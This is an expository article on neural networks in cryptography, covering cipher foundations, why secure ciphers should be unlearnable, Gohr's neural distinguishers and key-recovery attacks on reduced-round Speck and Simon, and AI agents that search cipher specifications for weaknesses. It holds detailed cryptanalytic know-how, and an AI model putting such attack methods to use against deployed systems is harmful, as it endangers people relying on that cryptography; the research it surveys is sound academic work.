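# Neural networks in cryptography: breaking ciphers, designing them, and the dual-use problem

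## How ciphers are attacked and where neural networks come in

Cryptography is the design of methods that keep information secret, or show who sent it, even when an opponent is listening. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break those methods. Neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are fitted to examples during training. Researchers have tried using them both to design ciphers and to break them. In theory, attackers had little reason to expect success, because a good cipher is almost by definition a function that no efficient program can learn from examples. The argument for this is correct, but it applies to fewer cases than it first seems to, and it doesn't cover most of the attacks in which neural networks have succeeded.

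### Keys, ciphers and rounds

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext that looks like noise. A key, which is a string of random bits, controls the scrambling, and the receiver needs the right key to undo it. Cryptographers assume the attacker knows everything about the method except the key.

In symmetric cryptography the sender and the receiver share one key. The simplest example is the one-time pad, which Kearns and Valiant use to introduce the subject in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, work first presented in 1989. Two people meet and write down the same long list of random bits. To send a message bit b later, the sender takes the next bit c from the list and transmits b ⊕ c, which is 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. The receiver combines the transmitted bit with c in the same way to recover b. An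 eavesdropper without the list sees a random bit whatever the message is, so no amount of computing can reveal b. However, the list must be as long as all the messages the two people will ever send each other.

Practical ciphers instead use one short key for many messages. The most widely used is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2001. AES is a block cipher, which means it encrypts a fixed amount of data at a time, in this case 128 bits. It scrambles each block by repeating a step called a round. Each round replaces small pieces of the block according to a fixed table, mixes the pieces together, and adds in bits derived from the key. A single round hides very little, so AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, uses ten.

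Hash functions compress a message of any length into a short fingerprint without a key. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a collision, meaning two different messages with the same fingerprint.

Public-key cryptography lets people communicate secretly without first meeting to share a key. Alice creates a function that anyone can compute but only she can reverse, because only she has an extra piece of information called the trapdoor. She publishes the function, Bob applies it to his message, and Alice reverses it. Digital signatures use the keys the other way around. The owner of the private key attaches a tag to a message, and anyone with the public key can check the tag. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), an AI company's account of attacks that its models found, explains that visiting a web page relies on both public-key and symmetric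 cryptography. The browser first checks the site's digital signature, and a symmetric cipher then protects the traffic.

### The hard problems under public-key schemes

A trapdoor function needs a problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other. For RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, the problem is factoring. Suppose Alice multiplies the primes 3 and 11 and publishes N = 33 together with the exponent 3. She uses the primes to find a private exponent, 7, such that 3 × 7 is one more than a multiple of (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20. Bob encrypts the number 4 as 4^3 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. Alice raises 31 to the 7th power, divides by 33, and gets the remainder 4. Anyone who can factor 33 can find the 7 the same way. With primes of three hundred digits each, no published method can factor N in feasible time on an ordinary computer.

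Elliptic-curve schemes rest on a different problem. An elliptic curve here is a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a point P to itself k times is quick even when k is extremely large, because repeated doubling takes only a few hundred steps. Recovering k from P and the result, which is called the elliptic-curve logarithm problem, appears to be very slow. A large quantum computer would solve both this problem and factoring, so cryptographers have turned to other problems, chiefly ones about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

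The lattice problem that matters most here is learning with errors (LWE). Someone picks a secret list of whole numbers s, publishes many linear equations in those numbers, and spoils each right-hand side with a small random error. All arithmetic is modulo some number q, which means that only remainders after division by q count. Each published sample is a pair (a, b) with

b = a·s + e (mod q),

where a is a random list of coefficients and e is the small error. The task is to find s. Take q = 17, the secret (4, 7), and errors of −1, 0 or 1:

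| Coefficients a | Exact value of a·s | Error | Published b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 2) | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| (3, 11) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| (8, 6) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 13) | 10 | +1 | 11 |

If there were no errors, two rows and school algebra would be enough to find the secret. Because of the errors, solving the first two rows gives the wrong answer, (6, 11). The third row shows that it is wrong, since 8 × 6 + 6 × 11 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 17, and the published value is 6. At this size, an attacker can try all 17 × 17 = 289 candidates and keep those that miss every row by at most 1. Two candidates, (4, 7) and (7, 0), remain after three rows, and the fourth row eliminates (7, 0). Real schemes have hundreds of unknowns, so an attacker can't try every candidate. School algebra fails too, because each step of adding and multiplying equations enlarges the errors until they hide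 the answer.

The exact right-hand sides for every possible secret, with any multiple of 17 added to each, form a regular grid in four dimensions, called a lattice. The published values (1, 3, 6, 11) are a point slightly off this lattice, and finding the secret amounts to finding the nearest lattice point. The security of the US post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on structured variants of such problems being hard to solve.

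None of these problems has been proven hard. People trust them because many able researchers have failed to solve them, and that trust may not last. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm, but said that the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

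### What an attacker may have, and what an attack costs

How secure a cipher is depends on what the attacker has to work with. *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, a 1991 survey by Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, lists the usual cases. The attacker may have only ciphertexts, or matching pairs of plaintext and ciphertext. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can get messages of their choice encrypted under the unknown key, and in a chosen-ciphertext attack, they can get ciphertexts of their choice decrypted.

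A scheme that resists one kind of attack can fail completely against another. Rivest's example is a signature scheme by Michael Rabin in which the signature on a number is its square root modulo N. Forging a signature from the public key alone is provably as hard as factoring N, but an attacker who can request signatures can easily find the factors. With N = 33, the attacker picks 4, squares it to get 16, and requests a signature on 16. The numbers 4, 7, 26 and 29 all have the square 16 modulo 33, and the signer cannot tell which one the attacker started from. If the reply is 7, the difference 7 − 4 = 3 is a factor of 33. If it is 26, the difference 22 shares the factor 11 with 33. The other two replies don't reveal a factor, so the attacker tries again.

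Cryptographers measure the work an attack takes in powers of two, since each extra key bit doubles the number of keys to try. A machine that tests a billion keys a second, roughly 2^30, would take about 34 years to try 2^60 keys, and a thousand such machines would take about twelve days. For 2^128 keys, the same thousand machines would need about 2^63 years. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a set of 191 codebreaking tasks for AI models, treats attacks beyond 2^60 as infeasible to run. That limit is reasonable for researchers on a budget, though a well-funded opponent could go somewhat further.

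Besides computation, an attack needs data, which the attacker has to get from the victim, and it may also need memory. The attack on 7-round AES that Anthropic's researchers set out to improve requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen plaintexts. No one could ever collect that much data, however fast their computers are.

### From a distinguisher to a practical break

The weakest useful attack on a cipher is a distinguisher, a procedure that tells the cipher's output from random data more often than chance. A distinguisher doesn't decrypt messages, but attackers often use one for key recovery, which means finding the secret key itself and is usually their goal. Suppose a distinguisher works against seven rounds of an eight-round cipher. The attacker collects ciphertexts, guesses the part of the key used in the last round, and undoes that round with the guess. A right guess produces genuine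 seven-round output, which the distinguisher flags, while a wrong guess produces something closer to random data. The attacker can therefore learn part of the key without trying every possible full key.

Since full ciphers are so strong, cryptanalysts mostly measure progress on reduced-round versions, which repeat the cipher's step fewer times. A single added round can make an attack much harder. Fluri and colleagues put the best known attacks on AES at about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. A laptop can run the five-round attack instantly and the six-round attack in hours or days, but the seven-round attack will remain theoretical. They also list the best attacks on several ciphers, all of which still require too much computation for anyone to run. The last column adds the work needed to try every key.

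| Cipher | Rounds attacked, of total | Work of the attack | Trying every key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^99 | 2^128 |
| ChaCha | 7 of 20 | 2^148.2 | 2^256 |
| Katan-32 | 124 of 254 | 2^76 | 2^80 |
| Present-80 | 29 of 31 | 2^78.87 | 2^80 |
| Simon-32/64 | 23 of 32 | 2^61.84 | 2^64 |
| Speck-32/64 | 14 of 22 | 2^60.58 | 2^64 |
| Skinny-64/64 | 17 of 32 | 2^61.8 | 2^64 |

Some of these margins are thin. The attack on 29 rounds of Present-80 only slightly more than halves the work of trying every key. Cryptanalysts still count it because beating exhaustive search by any margin shows that the cipher, at that number of rounds, has structure that an ideal cipher would lack.

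A theoretical break is an attack on the full scheme that takes less work than its designers claimed but still needs too many resources to run. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a 2^90 attack on a scheme with a claimed security of 128 bits. A practical break can be carried out. SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum standardisation, reached the fourth round of NIST's process before researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop. A practical break is also easier to verify because it produces a witness, such as a recovered key, that anyone can check in moments, whereas verifying a theoretical break means reading an argument about the resources the attack needs.

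### Pseudorandom functions

"Looks like noise" needs a definition. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), supplied the one still in use. Picture a sealed box that holds one of two things. Either it holds the cipher with a random key s, written F_s, or it holds a truly random function R, which answers each new input with fresh coin tosses and gives the same answer if the input comes again. A distinguisher D sends in inputs of its choice, adapting them to the earlier replies, and finally accepts or rejects. Its advantage is

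Adv(D) = | Pr[D accepts when the box holds F_s] − Pr[D accepts when the box holds R] |.

An advantage of 0 means that D does no better than guessing, and an advantage of 1 means that it is always right. *Pseudorandom Functions*, a later survey by Bogdanov and Rosen, defines F as a (t, ε)-pseudorandom function if no distinguisher of size at most t has an advantage above ε. Size is the number of logic gates in D and serves as the measure of work.

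A simple example of the formula uses the insecure cipher F_s(x) = x ⊕ s on 8-bit blocks, which is a one-time pad that reuses its key. D sends in two different inputs and accepts if the outputs differ in exactly the positions where the inputs differ. This always happens with the cipher but has probability 1/256 with a random function, so D has an advantage of 255/256 after two queries.

A block cipher never sends two inputs to the same output, so the fair comparison for AES is with a random permutation, a random reshuffling of all possible blocks. Bogdanov and Rosen note that this notion of security was a criterion in the cipher's design. It requires only that nobody with bounded resources can distinguish the cipher from a random permutation. The definition therefore allows AES to produce only a tiny fraction of the functions that chance could. An AES key has 128 bits, while the table for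 a random function on 128-bit blocks would take 2^135 bits.

### Why a secure cipher should be unlearnable

Goldreich and colleagues opened their paper with a challenge from Alan Turing. He had set up a small program on a Manchester computer that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another, and he wrote that he "would defy anyone to learn from these replies" enough to predict the next. Pseudorandom functions make this challenge precise, and the proof that a learner must fail is only a few lines long.

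Suppose an efficient learner, such as a neural network, trains on a batch of inputs and outputs of F_s and then predicts the first output bit on a fresh input z with 60% accuracy. This learner yields a distinguisher, which queries the box on a batch of inputs, trains the learner on the replies, queries the box on z, and accepts if the learner's prediction was right. If the box holds the cipher, the distinguisher accepts 60% of the time. If it holds a random function, the reply on z is independent of the training data, so the distinguisher accepts exactly half the time. The advantage is 0.1, and the distinguisher needs only one query and one comparison beyond what the learner uses. So if the cipher is pseudorandom against attackers of that size, with ε below 0.1, no such learner exists.

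A single line of intercepted text is enough to determine the key, so the difficulty lies entirely in computing it. Rivest recalls Claude Shannon's estimate that the number of letters of ciphertext needed is the number of bits in the key divided by the redundancy of the language, which Rivest puts at about 2.3 bits per letter for English. For a 128-bit key, that is about 56 letters.

Goldreich and colleagues proved a stronger result, in which the learner faces a much easier test. It may query the function on any inputs it likes, then choose a new input to be tested on. It receives two strings, the true output and a random one, and must tell which is which. They showed that an efficient algorithm can do better than a coin toss on this test if and only if an efficient distinguisher exists. The less obvious half of the proof uses a distinguisher to build such a learner. The learner answers the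 distinguisher's queries truthfully up to a randomly chosen point, answers the next query with one of the two strings, and answers the rest with random strings. It then bases its guess on the distinguisher's verdict. A distinguisher that makes P queries and has advantage δ gives the learner a smaller advantage of δ/(2P). The researchers concluded that if one-way functions (functions easy to compute and hard to invert) exist, a scientific law may be impossible to discover even if it is simple, open to experiment and needed only approximately.

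Kearns and Valiant then brought the argument close to neural networks by treating the eavesdropper, Eve, as a learning algorithm. Alice's function f is public, so Eve can make as many examples of its inverse as she likes by picking any x, computing f(x), and recording f(x) as the input and x as the output. This is a fair learning problem because a compact program for the inverse exists, and Alice runs it whenever she decrypts. If Eve could learn the inverse from her examples, she could read messages sent to Alice.

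They showed how simple the unlearnable functions can be. By including some intermediate results of the decryption in each example, they made the rest of the calculation shallow enough for Boolean formulae, small finite automata, and constant-depth threshold circuits, which they describe as a simplified form of neural network. Any efficient method that learned one of these classes even slightly better than guessing could be used to break RSA and factor a large family of integers. If those cryptographic problems are hard, there are functions that a small network could compute with the right weights but that no efficient training procedure of any kind can learn from examples.

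Rivest matched concepts in cryptography to concepts in machine learning. The secret key corresponds to the function a learner is trying to find, and the set of possible keys to the class of candidate functions. Known plaintext corresponds to random examples, and chosen plaintext to a learner's queries. He also noted a difference that matters for neural networks: attackers normally want the exact key, because the set of functions in a typical cipher "normally does not admit good approximations". Gradient descent relies on nearly correct answers scoring better than others, but under a good cipher a key with one wrong bit decrypts to noise, just as any other wrong key does. Even so, Rivest suggested that back-propagation, the standard way of training neural networks, might be worth trying in cryptanalysis.

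### Where the argument stops

The argument that training will fail against a cipher assumes that the cipher is pseudorandom, which nobody has proved for AES or any other cipher in use. Bogdanov and Rosen point out that a proof that pseudorandom functions exist at all would also prove that P differs from NP, and so settle the most famous question in theoretical computer science. If a network learned to predict full AES, the theorem behind the argument would still hold, but AES would be broken. The argument is therefore a reason to expect training to fail only if we already have other reasons to trust the cipher.

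The classic results are also asymptotic. They rule out learners whose running time grows polynomially with key length as keys get longer without limit. AES-128 has a fixed key length, so an attack that reduced the work of breaking it from 2^128 to 2^70 operations would be disastrous for users without contradicting any asymptotic theorem. The version with explicit t and ε does apply to a single cipher, but the values of t and ε are estimates based on the best attacks so far.

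Reduced-round ciphers fall outside the premise. No designer claims that five rounds of AES are pseudorandom, and an attack of 2^16 operations shows that they are not. A learner may well succeed against such ciphers, and neural distinguishers had their first successes here, beginning with a network that Aron Gohr trained in 2019 on weakened versions of Speck, a small block cipher. Experiments must determine how many rounds such a network can reach and whether it finds anything that a human analyst had missed.

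Another gap is that the advantage formula averages over a particular distribution of secret keys, so a scheme that draws its keys differently poses a different problem. In the LWE example above, an attacker who knew that both entries of the secret were 0 or 1 would have four candidates instead of 289. Designers sometimes prefer secrets that are small or mostly zero because they make computation faster. Several teams have trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on LWE samples with such secrets.

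The distinguisher in the definition sees only inputs and outputs. A real attacker may also be able to measure a chip's heat, power use and running time, each of which can depend on the key. These side channels often carry information about a single early step of the cipher, before the rounds have scrambled anything. Matching noisy power traces to the values the chip was handling is an ordinary classification problem, a kind of task neural networks do well, and a cipher that is secure under the definition offers no protection against it.

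Rivest observed that every positive result in learning theory also gives cipher designers a class of functions to avoid, since a cipher built around a learnable function is open to attack by learning. If a network quickly learns a pattern in a draft cipher's output, that is a similar warning. Some researchers have used networks as the ciphers themselves. Kearns and Valiant's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it implies that even shallow threshold circuits can compute functions too hard to learn. But those circuits are built to carry out RSA decryption, and nothing in the theorem suggests that a network trained by ordinary means would be nearly as hard to predict.

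The last gap, which has mattered most since 2026, is that the argument does not establish whether the cipher meets the definition of pseudorandomness. If it does, the bound applies to every distinguisher of size t, including those with complete knowledge of the design built in. But a mathematician who studies the specification and finds a shortcut has shown that the cipher was never pseudorandom at that level of work. A language model that reasons about the specification is looking for the same kind of shortcut, and a theorem that assumes the cipher is secure gives no reason to expect the model to fail.

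### Trained networks and agents

"Neural network" therefore refers to two different things in this field. In the older work, a researcher generates many examples from one cipher, such as pairs of ciphertexts labelled "real" or "random", and trains a network from scratch to tell them apart. The network never receives a description of the cipher. It stores what it learns in its weights, which are hard to interpret, and the researcher usually has to train again for a different cipher or even a different number of rounds. *Researchers extend the use of deep learning for distinguishing encrypted text*, an article from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, compares the search for a secret key to the search for the right weights. The two problems have a similar form, but slightly wrong weights usually still work, while a slightly wrong key does not.

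An agent is a language model that works through a long task by running tools and code. It too is a neural network, but it was trained mainly on text, including published cryptography, and it approaches a cipher much as a researcher would. In Fluri and colleagues' experiments, the agent receives a scheme's source code and documentation, looks for a weakness, and picks a security game to attack, such as recovering the key or forging a message. It then writes a program that plays the game against a separate controller, which holds the secrets and answers only permitted queries. The attack counts as successful if the program wins again when the controller reruns it with fresh random values. Anthropic also gave its agents the published literature and mathematical software so that they could test ideas on small cases before committing to one.

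The two also fail in different ways. A trained distinguisher that has found nothing scores 50% on fresh data, so the researcher can tell that it has failed. An agent that has found nothing may still produce a long, plausible argument for an attack that does not work, which is why Fluri and colleagues accept only programs that run and win. When an agent succeeds, it produces an ordinary algorithm that people can read, correct and improve, and that anyone with a copy can run without the model that found it.

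## Detecting patterns in encrypted data with neural networks

Until 2019, training networks on the output of modern ciphers had achieved very little. Bellini and Rossi reviewed the earlier attempts and found successes only against historical ciphers, simplified versions of modern ones, and ciphers that already had a conventional attack. In *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Gohr (2019) reported that a small network had beaten a very strong conventional method on a weakened version of Speck, despite Bruce Schneier's warning, quoted in the paper, that neural networks do not suit "the high-entropy, seemingly random world of cryptography". Gohr gave the network a much narrower task than reading messages or guessing keys. He took the task from differential cryptanalysis, a method that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published in 1990.

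### Following a difference through a cipher

In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts two plaintexts that differ in chosen bits and looks at how the ciphertexts differ. "Difference" here means the XOR of the two values, x ⊕ x′, which has a 1 wherever they disagree. It is useful because the key drops out of it. If a cipher adds the same key k to both values, then (x ⊕ k) ⊕ (x′ ⊕ k) = x ⊕ x′. Rotating the bits of both values only moves the difference around. Uncertainty enters at the nonlinear steps, where the outcome depends on the values themselves. For such a step f on b-bit inputs, an input difference Δx turns into an output difference Δy with probability

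P(Δx → Δy) = #{x : f(x) ⊕ f(x ⊕ Δx) = Δy} / 2^b.

A difference distribution table lists the probability of each output difference for a given input difference. With an ideal 32-bit cipher, every possible output difference would have the same probability, 1/(2^32 − 1). If some differences turn up much more often than that, the attacker has a distinguisher.

The US National Security Agency published the Speck family in 2013 for small devices. Its smallest member, Speck32/64, encrypts 32-bit blocks under a 64-bit key in 22 rounds. Each round takes a left half l and a right half r of 16 bits each, together with a 16-bit round key k:

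l_{i+1} = ((l_i ⋙ 7) ⊞ r_i) ⊕ k_i

r_{i+1} = (r_i ⋘ 2) ⊕ l_{i+1}

The arrows denote rotating the bits right or left, and ⊞ is ordinary addition that drops any carry out of the top bit. Addition is the only nonlinear step, because changing a bit may or may not change the carry into the next bit.

Gohr used pairs of plaintexts that differ only in bit 6 of the left half, counting from 0 on the right (0x0040/0000 in hexadecimal). The first rotation moves this difference to bit 15, the top bit, where any carry is discarded. After one round, the difference is therefore always the top bit of each half. In the second round, the rotation moves the left half's difference to bit 8, and carries can spread it to higher bits. It stays in bit 8 half the time, spreads to bit 9 and stops a quarter of the time, spreads to bit 10 and stops an eighth of the time, and so on, which gives eight possible differences.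 After five rounds, the most likely single path has a probability of only 2^−13, according to Benamira, Gerault and colleagues in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (2021), but this is still far higher than chance.

### Training the distinguisher

Gohr generated ten million examples, each consisting of two ciphertexts and a label. In half of them the plaintexts had the chosen difference, and in the other half they were unrelated. Every example used a fresh random key, so the network had to learn something about Speck itself rather than memorise one key.

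The network receives the two ciphertexts as four rows of 16 bits, one row for each half. Its first layer combines the four bits at each position, much as the cipher's XORs do. One to ten further blocks then compare neighbouring positions, which suits a cipher whose nonlinearity comes from carries. The output is a score v between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as "real". The network has about 100,000 adjustable numbers. For five to seven rounds, a few minutes of training on one graphics card was enough to beat the difference table. This training failed for eight rounds, so Gohr trained the network in stages, first on an easier pattern that appears partway through the cipher and then on all eight rounds with many more examples.

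For comparison, Gohr computed the probability of every output difference that could follow from his input difference, treating the round keys as independent. This took far more computation than the training, about 300 days of processor time and 70 gigabytes of memory according to *deep speck*, the repository with Gohr's code. The resulting classifier labels a pair real if its output difference is more likely than it would be by chance.

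| Rounds | Accuracy of the difference table | Accuracy of the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

A gap of three percentage points matters because no method that uses only the difference can beat a complete table of probabilities. A network that does beat the table must be using something else in the ciphertexts. At eight rounds, though, the gap is only about twice the reported margin of error.

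### From weak scores to a reliable verdict

An attacker can do a great deal with a classifier that is right 51% of the time, provided that many pairs are available and are either all real or all random. Bao, Guo and colleagues, in *Enhancing Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis* (2022), give the formula that Gohr's attack uses to combine the scores:

s = Σ log2( v_i / (1 − v_i) ).

If the network gives a pair a score of v, the odds that the pair is real are v/(1 − v), and adding the logarithms of these odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds. Suppose a network is right on 60% of pairs and its score is always either 0.6 or 0.4. Each 0.6 adds log2(1.5) = 0.585 to the sum, and each 0.4 subtracts the same amount. If 61 of 101 pairs score 0.6 and 40 score 0.4, the sum is 21 × 0.585 = 12.3. The combined odds that the pairs are real are then 2^12.3, or about 5,000 to 1.

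A network that classifies single pairs with 60% accuracy gets an average of 60.6 out of 101 real pairs right, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The sum is negative, and the verdict wrong, only if the network gets 50 or fewer right, which happens about 2% of the time. Accuracy on the batch is therefore about 98%.

The number of pairs needed grows with the inverse square of the classifier's margin over 50% accuracy. By the same calculation, 98% reliability takes about 75 pairs at Gohr's seven-round accuracy and about 5,400 at his eight-round accuracy. An attacker would need somewhat fewer because real scores vary and confident ones weigh more in the sum, but the extra round would still require many times more data.

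### Recovering the key of 11-round Speck

The attack extends the seven-round distinguisher to nine rounds by adding one round at each end. The first round requires no key guess because Speck mixes in the round key only after the addition. The attacker chooses the two values that should appear after that round and runs the round backwards with a key of zero to get the plaintexts. The true key then changes both values in the same way, which preserves their difference. For the ninth round, the attacker guesses the 16-bit key, undoes the round and sums the distinguisher's scores over all the pairs. Gohr ran this attack 1,000 times with 64 chosen pairs each. The right key ranked first in 35.8% of trials with the network and in 13% with the difference table.

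To reach 11 rounds, Gohr put two rounds of ordinary differential cryptanalysis in front of the neural network. He started from another input difference, which sometimes turns into 0x0040/0000 after two rounds. Most pairs fail to follow this path, the attacker can't see which ones succeed, and a single success gives only one weak score. Gohr addressed this with neutral bits, plaintext bits that the attacker can flip in both messages without affecting whether the pair follows the path. Six neutral bits turn one pair into 64 pairs that succeed or fail together, so the attacker can sum their scores.

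Gohr also avoided trying all 65,536 keys for the last round. A nearly correct key is no more useful than any other wrong key for decrypting a whole cipher, but when the attacker undoes only one round, a round key with one wrong bit leaves most of the state correct. The network's score then drops by an amount that depends on which bit is wrong, and Gohr measured these drops in advance. During the attack, he tried a few keys, worked out which other keys would best explain their scores, and tried those next. This search needed millions of times fewer trial decryptions than earlier attacks.

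The attack takes an average of 15 minutes on one thread of a desktop processor, which Gohr converts to about 2^38 encryptions. The best earlier attack, from Dinur's *Improved Differential Cryptanalysis of Round-Reduced Speck* (2014), needs about 2^46. Both attacks use roughly 2^14 chosen plaintexts. Dinur follows a likely difference through the early rounds, recovers the keys of the last four rounds, and runs Speck's key derivation backwards to get the main key.

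The figure of 2^38 is an estimate based on running time, because a network performs multiplications rather than Speck encryptions. Bao, Guo and colleagues assume 2^28 encryptions per second, and 15 minutes at that rate is just under 2^38. They also list a success rate of 52% for Gohr's attack. An attacker who has to run it twice would still do about a hundred times less work than Dinur's attack requires.

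### What the network was using

In his own test of what the networks had learned, the real-differences experiment, Gohr XORed the same random 32-bit mask into both ciphertexts of a real pair. The mask leaves the difference unchanged but scrambles the individual values, so a network that used only the difference could not tell masked pairs from unmasked ones. Without retraining, Gohr's networks told them apart with 70.7% accuracy at five rounds, 60.6% at six and 55.1% at seven. They failed only when the mask repeated the same 16 bits in both halves. Such a mask has the same effect as changing the last round key, so the failure shows that the networks weren't exploiting the way Speck derives its round keys.

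To find the missing information, Benamira and colleagues trained new networks on the differences alone. Accuracy fell to 90.6%, 75.4% and 58.3% for five, six and seven rounds, close to that of the difference table. They then took real pairs that the five-round network had scored very highly and decrypted them step by step with the true keys. Two rounds back, the differences agreed in particular bit positions. About 88% of real pairs fit this pattern at the third round, and the network classified 99.3% of those as real, so it was in effect detecting a pattern from two rounds earlier.

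They then built a distinguisher without a neural network. For each ciphertext pair, it tries every value of the 12 relevant key bits in the last round and undoes that round with each. It looks up each resulting difference in a frequency table built from ten million pairs and averages the results. Its accuracy was 93.0% at five rounds, 78.8% at six and 60.3% at seven. This matched Gohr's network at five and six rounds and was 1.3 percentage points lower at seven. The two methods classified 97.6% of five-round pairs the same way, and they estimated that the version without a network needed slightly less computation.

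Experiments by Benamira and colleagues also explain Gohr's choice of input difference. Another difference, 0x2800/0010, has a five-round path with probability 2^−9, sixteen times that of the best path from Gohr's 0x0040/0000. A conventional analyst would prefer it, yet a network trained on it reached only 75.85% accuracy. Benamira and colleagues think Gohr's difference works better because it has the most likely path over three or four rounds. A strong bias there still leaves traces across many output differences one or two rounds later, and a network can combine all those traces, while a conventional attack relies on one particular output difference.

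The network typically called only about 75% of random pairs real when they were made with one of the most common output differences, although a difference table would have accepted them all. Bao, Lu and colleagues, in *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis* (2023), suspected that the network was using a rule about two bits, since one of the four possible combinations would account for the rejected quarter. They traced the rule to the last addition. Whether a difference spreads through a carry depends on the actual bits being added, and the attacker knows one of the two numbers, because XORing the two halves of a Speck ciphertext cancels the last round key and, after a rotation, gives the right half from the round before. For some values of that half, a given difference is much less likely than the table's average suggests. They found that adding rules for these cases improved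 the difference table's accuracy but not the network's, which suggests that the network had already learned them or something equivalent.

Other ciphers may offer nothing of this kind. Gohr, Leander and Neumann (2022), in *An Assessment of Differential-Neural Distinguishers*, showed that for a whole class of ciphers a network can use differential features only. Speck's sibling Simon32/64, also from the NSA, is one example. Its round has the form

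x_{i+1} = ((x_i ⋘ 1) & (x_i ⋘ 8)) ⊕ (x_i ⋘ 2) ⊕ y_i ⊕ k_i,  y_{i+1} = x_i,

where & is a bitwise AND. The ciphertext contains x_i in full, so anyone can compute the nonlinear part of the last round and strip it off. This leaves the previous state with a different round key covering each half. If those keys are random and independent, the values carry no information and only the difference remains. Bao, Guo and colleagues saw this in practice, since their networks for a given number of rounds of Simon did slightly worse than a difference table for one round fewer.

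Many later papers reported higher accuracies from networks that read several ciphertext pairs at once. But a single-pair network also becomes more accurate when its scores are summed over several pairs, as in the example above. When Gohr and colleagues corrected for this, they found that the gains were marginal at most.

### Attacks on more rounds

Extending the attack beyond 11 rounds requires either training a longer distinguisher or putting more conventional rounds in front of it. Longer conventional paths have fewer neutral bits, so they leave too few related pairs to make up for a weak distinguisher. Bao, Guo and colleagues got more pairs by also using groups of bits that work only when flipped together and bits that are neutral only under certain conditions. This gave a better 12-round attack and the first practical 13-round attack. The table compares the neural attacks with conventional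 ones, using figures that they and Bao, Lu and colleagues compiled. Trying every key would take 2^64 trials.

| Rounds | Attack on Speck32/64 | Work | Chosen plaintexts | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | Conventional, 2014 | 2^46 | 2^14 | not given |
| 11 | Neural, 2019 | 2^38 | 2^13.6 | 52% |
| 12 | Conventional, 2014 | 2^51 | 2^19 | not given |
| 12 | Neural, 2022 | 2^44.89 | 2^22 | 86% |
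| 13 | Conventional, 2014 | 2^57 | 2^25 | not given |
| 13 | Neural, 2022 | 2^50.17 | 2^29 | 82%, for half of all keys |
| 13 | Neural, later | 2^44.36 | 2^27 | 21%, for half of all keys |
| 13 | Conventional, later | 2^50.16 | 2^31.13 | 63% |
| 14 | Neural, later | 2^60.36 | 2^27 | 21%, for half of all keys |
| 14 | Conventional, later | 2^60.58 | 2^30.26 | 76% |
| 15 | Conventional, later | 2^62.25 | 2^30.39 | not given |

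The neural attacks clearly beat the methods of 2014, but conventional methods have improved since. At 13 rounds, conventional attacks now take about as much work as the neural attack of 2022, though they need more data. A later neural attack on 13 rounds takes less than a fiftieth of the work of either, but it succeeds only 21% of the time, and only for half of all keys. At 11 rounds, a conventional attack now recovers the full key in seconds with about 2^25 operations, although it needs thousands of times more chosen plaintexts than Gohr's. The 14-round attack that Fluri and colleagues list as the best known is conventional and takes about one eleventh of the work of trying every key. Conventional attacks on 15 rounds also exist, but the better one takes only about a third of the work of trying every key.

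Bao, Lu and colleagues used a network to break 14 rounds in only 2^35.59 operations, but in a setting that favours the attacker much more. In their related-key attack, the attacker sees encryptions under two unknown keys whose difference is known. The attack works for only 2^42 of the 2^64 possible keys, or about one in four million, and is only about 85 times faster than trying every key in that smaller set.

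Neural networks have done less well on the cipher Simon, where conventional attacks reach 23 of the 32 rounds. Bao, Guo and colleagues attacked 16 rounds using 2^21 chosen plaintexts. That is hundreds of times fewer than a conventional attack on the same number of rounds needs, but their attack took tens of thousands of times more computation.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks*, studied Simon32/64 and a related cipher, Simeck32/64, with a different relation between the two plaintexts. Simeck is a variant of Simon with different rotations and a nonlinear way of deriving its round keys. Both ciphers use only AND, XOR and rotation in their rounds, so rotating all the inputs of a round, including its key, rotates its output. Constants that the designers add when deriving the round keys disturb this symmetry. A rotational-XOR attack therefore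 tracks pairs (x, x′) where x′ = (x ⋘ λ) ⊕ α, and α accounts for the disturbance. This attack also needs two related keys.

Liu and colleagues trained networks on every such relation with one or two active bits in α, then tested which ciphertext bits mattered and found that the left half had almost no effect. Dropping it let them fit more pairs into each example, and their distinguishers reached 14 rounds of Simon and 17 of Simeck, with accuracies of 52.4% and 50.4%. They recovered keys for 15 rounds of Simon in 75% of runs and for 17 rounds of Simeck in 40%, without restricting the attack to weak keys. They acknowledge that these attacks seem weak compared with earlier neural ones, because they cannot be extended with the conventional rounds in front that other attacks rely on.

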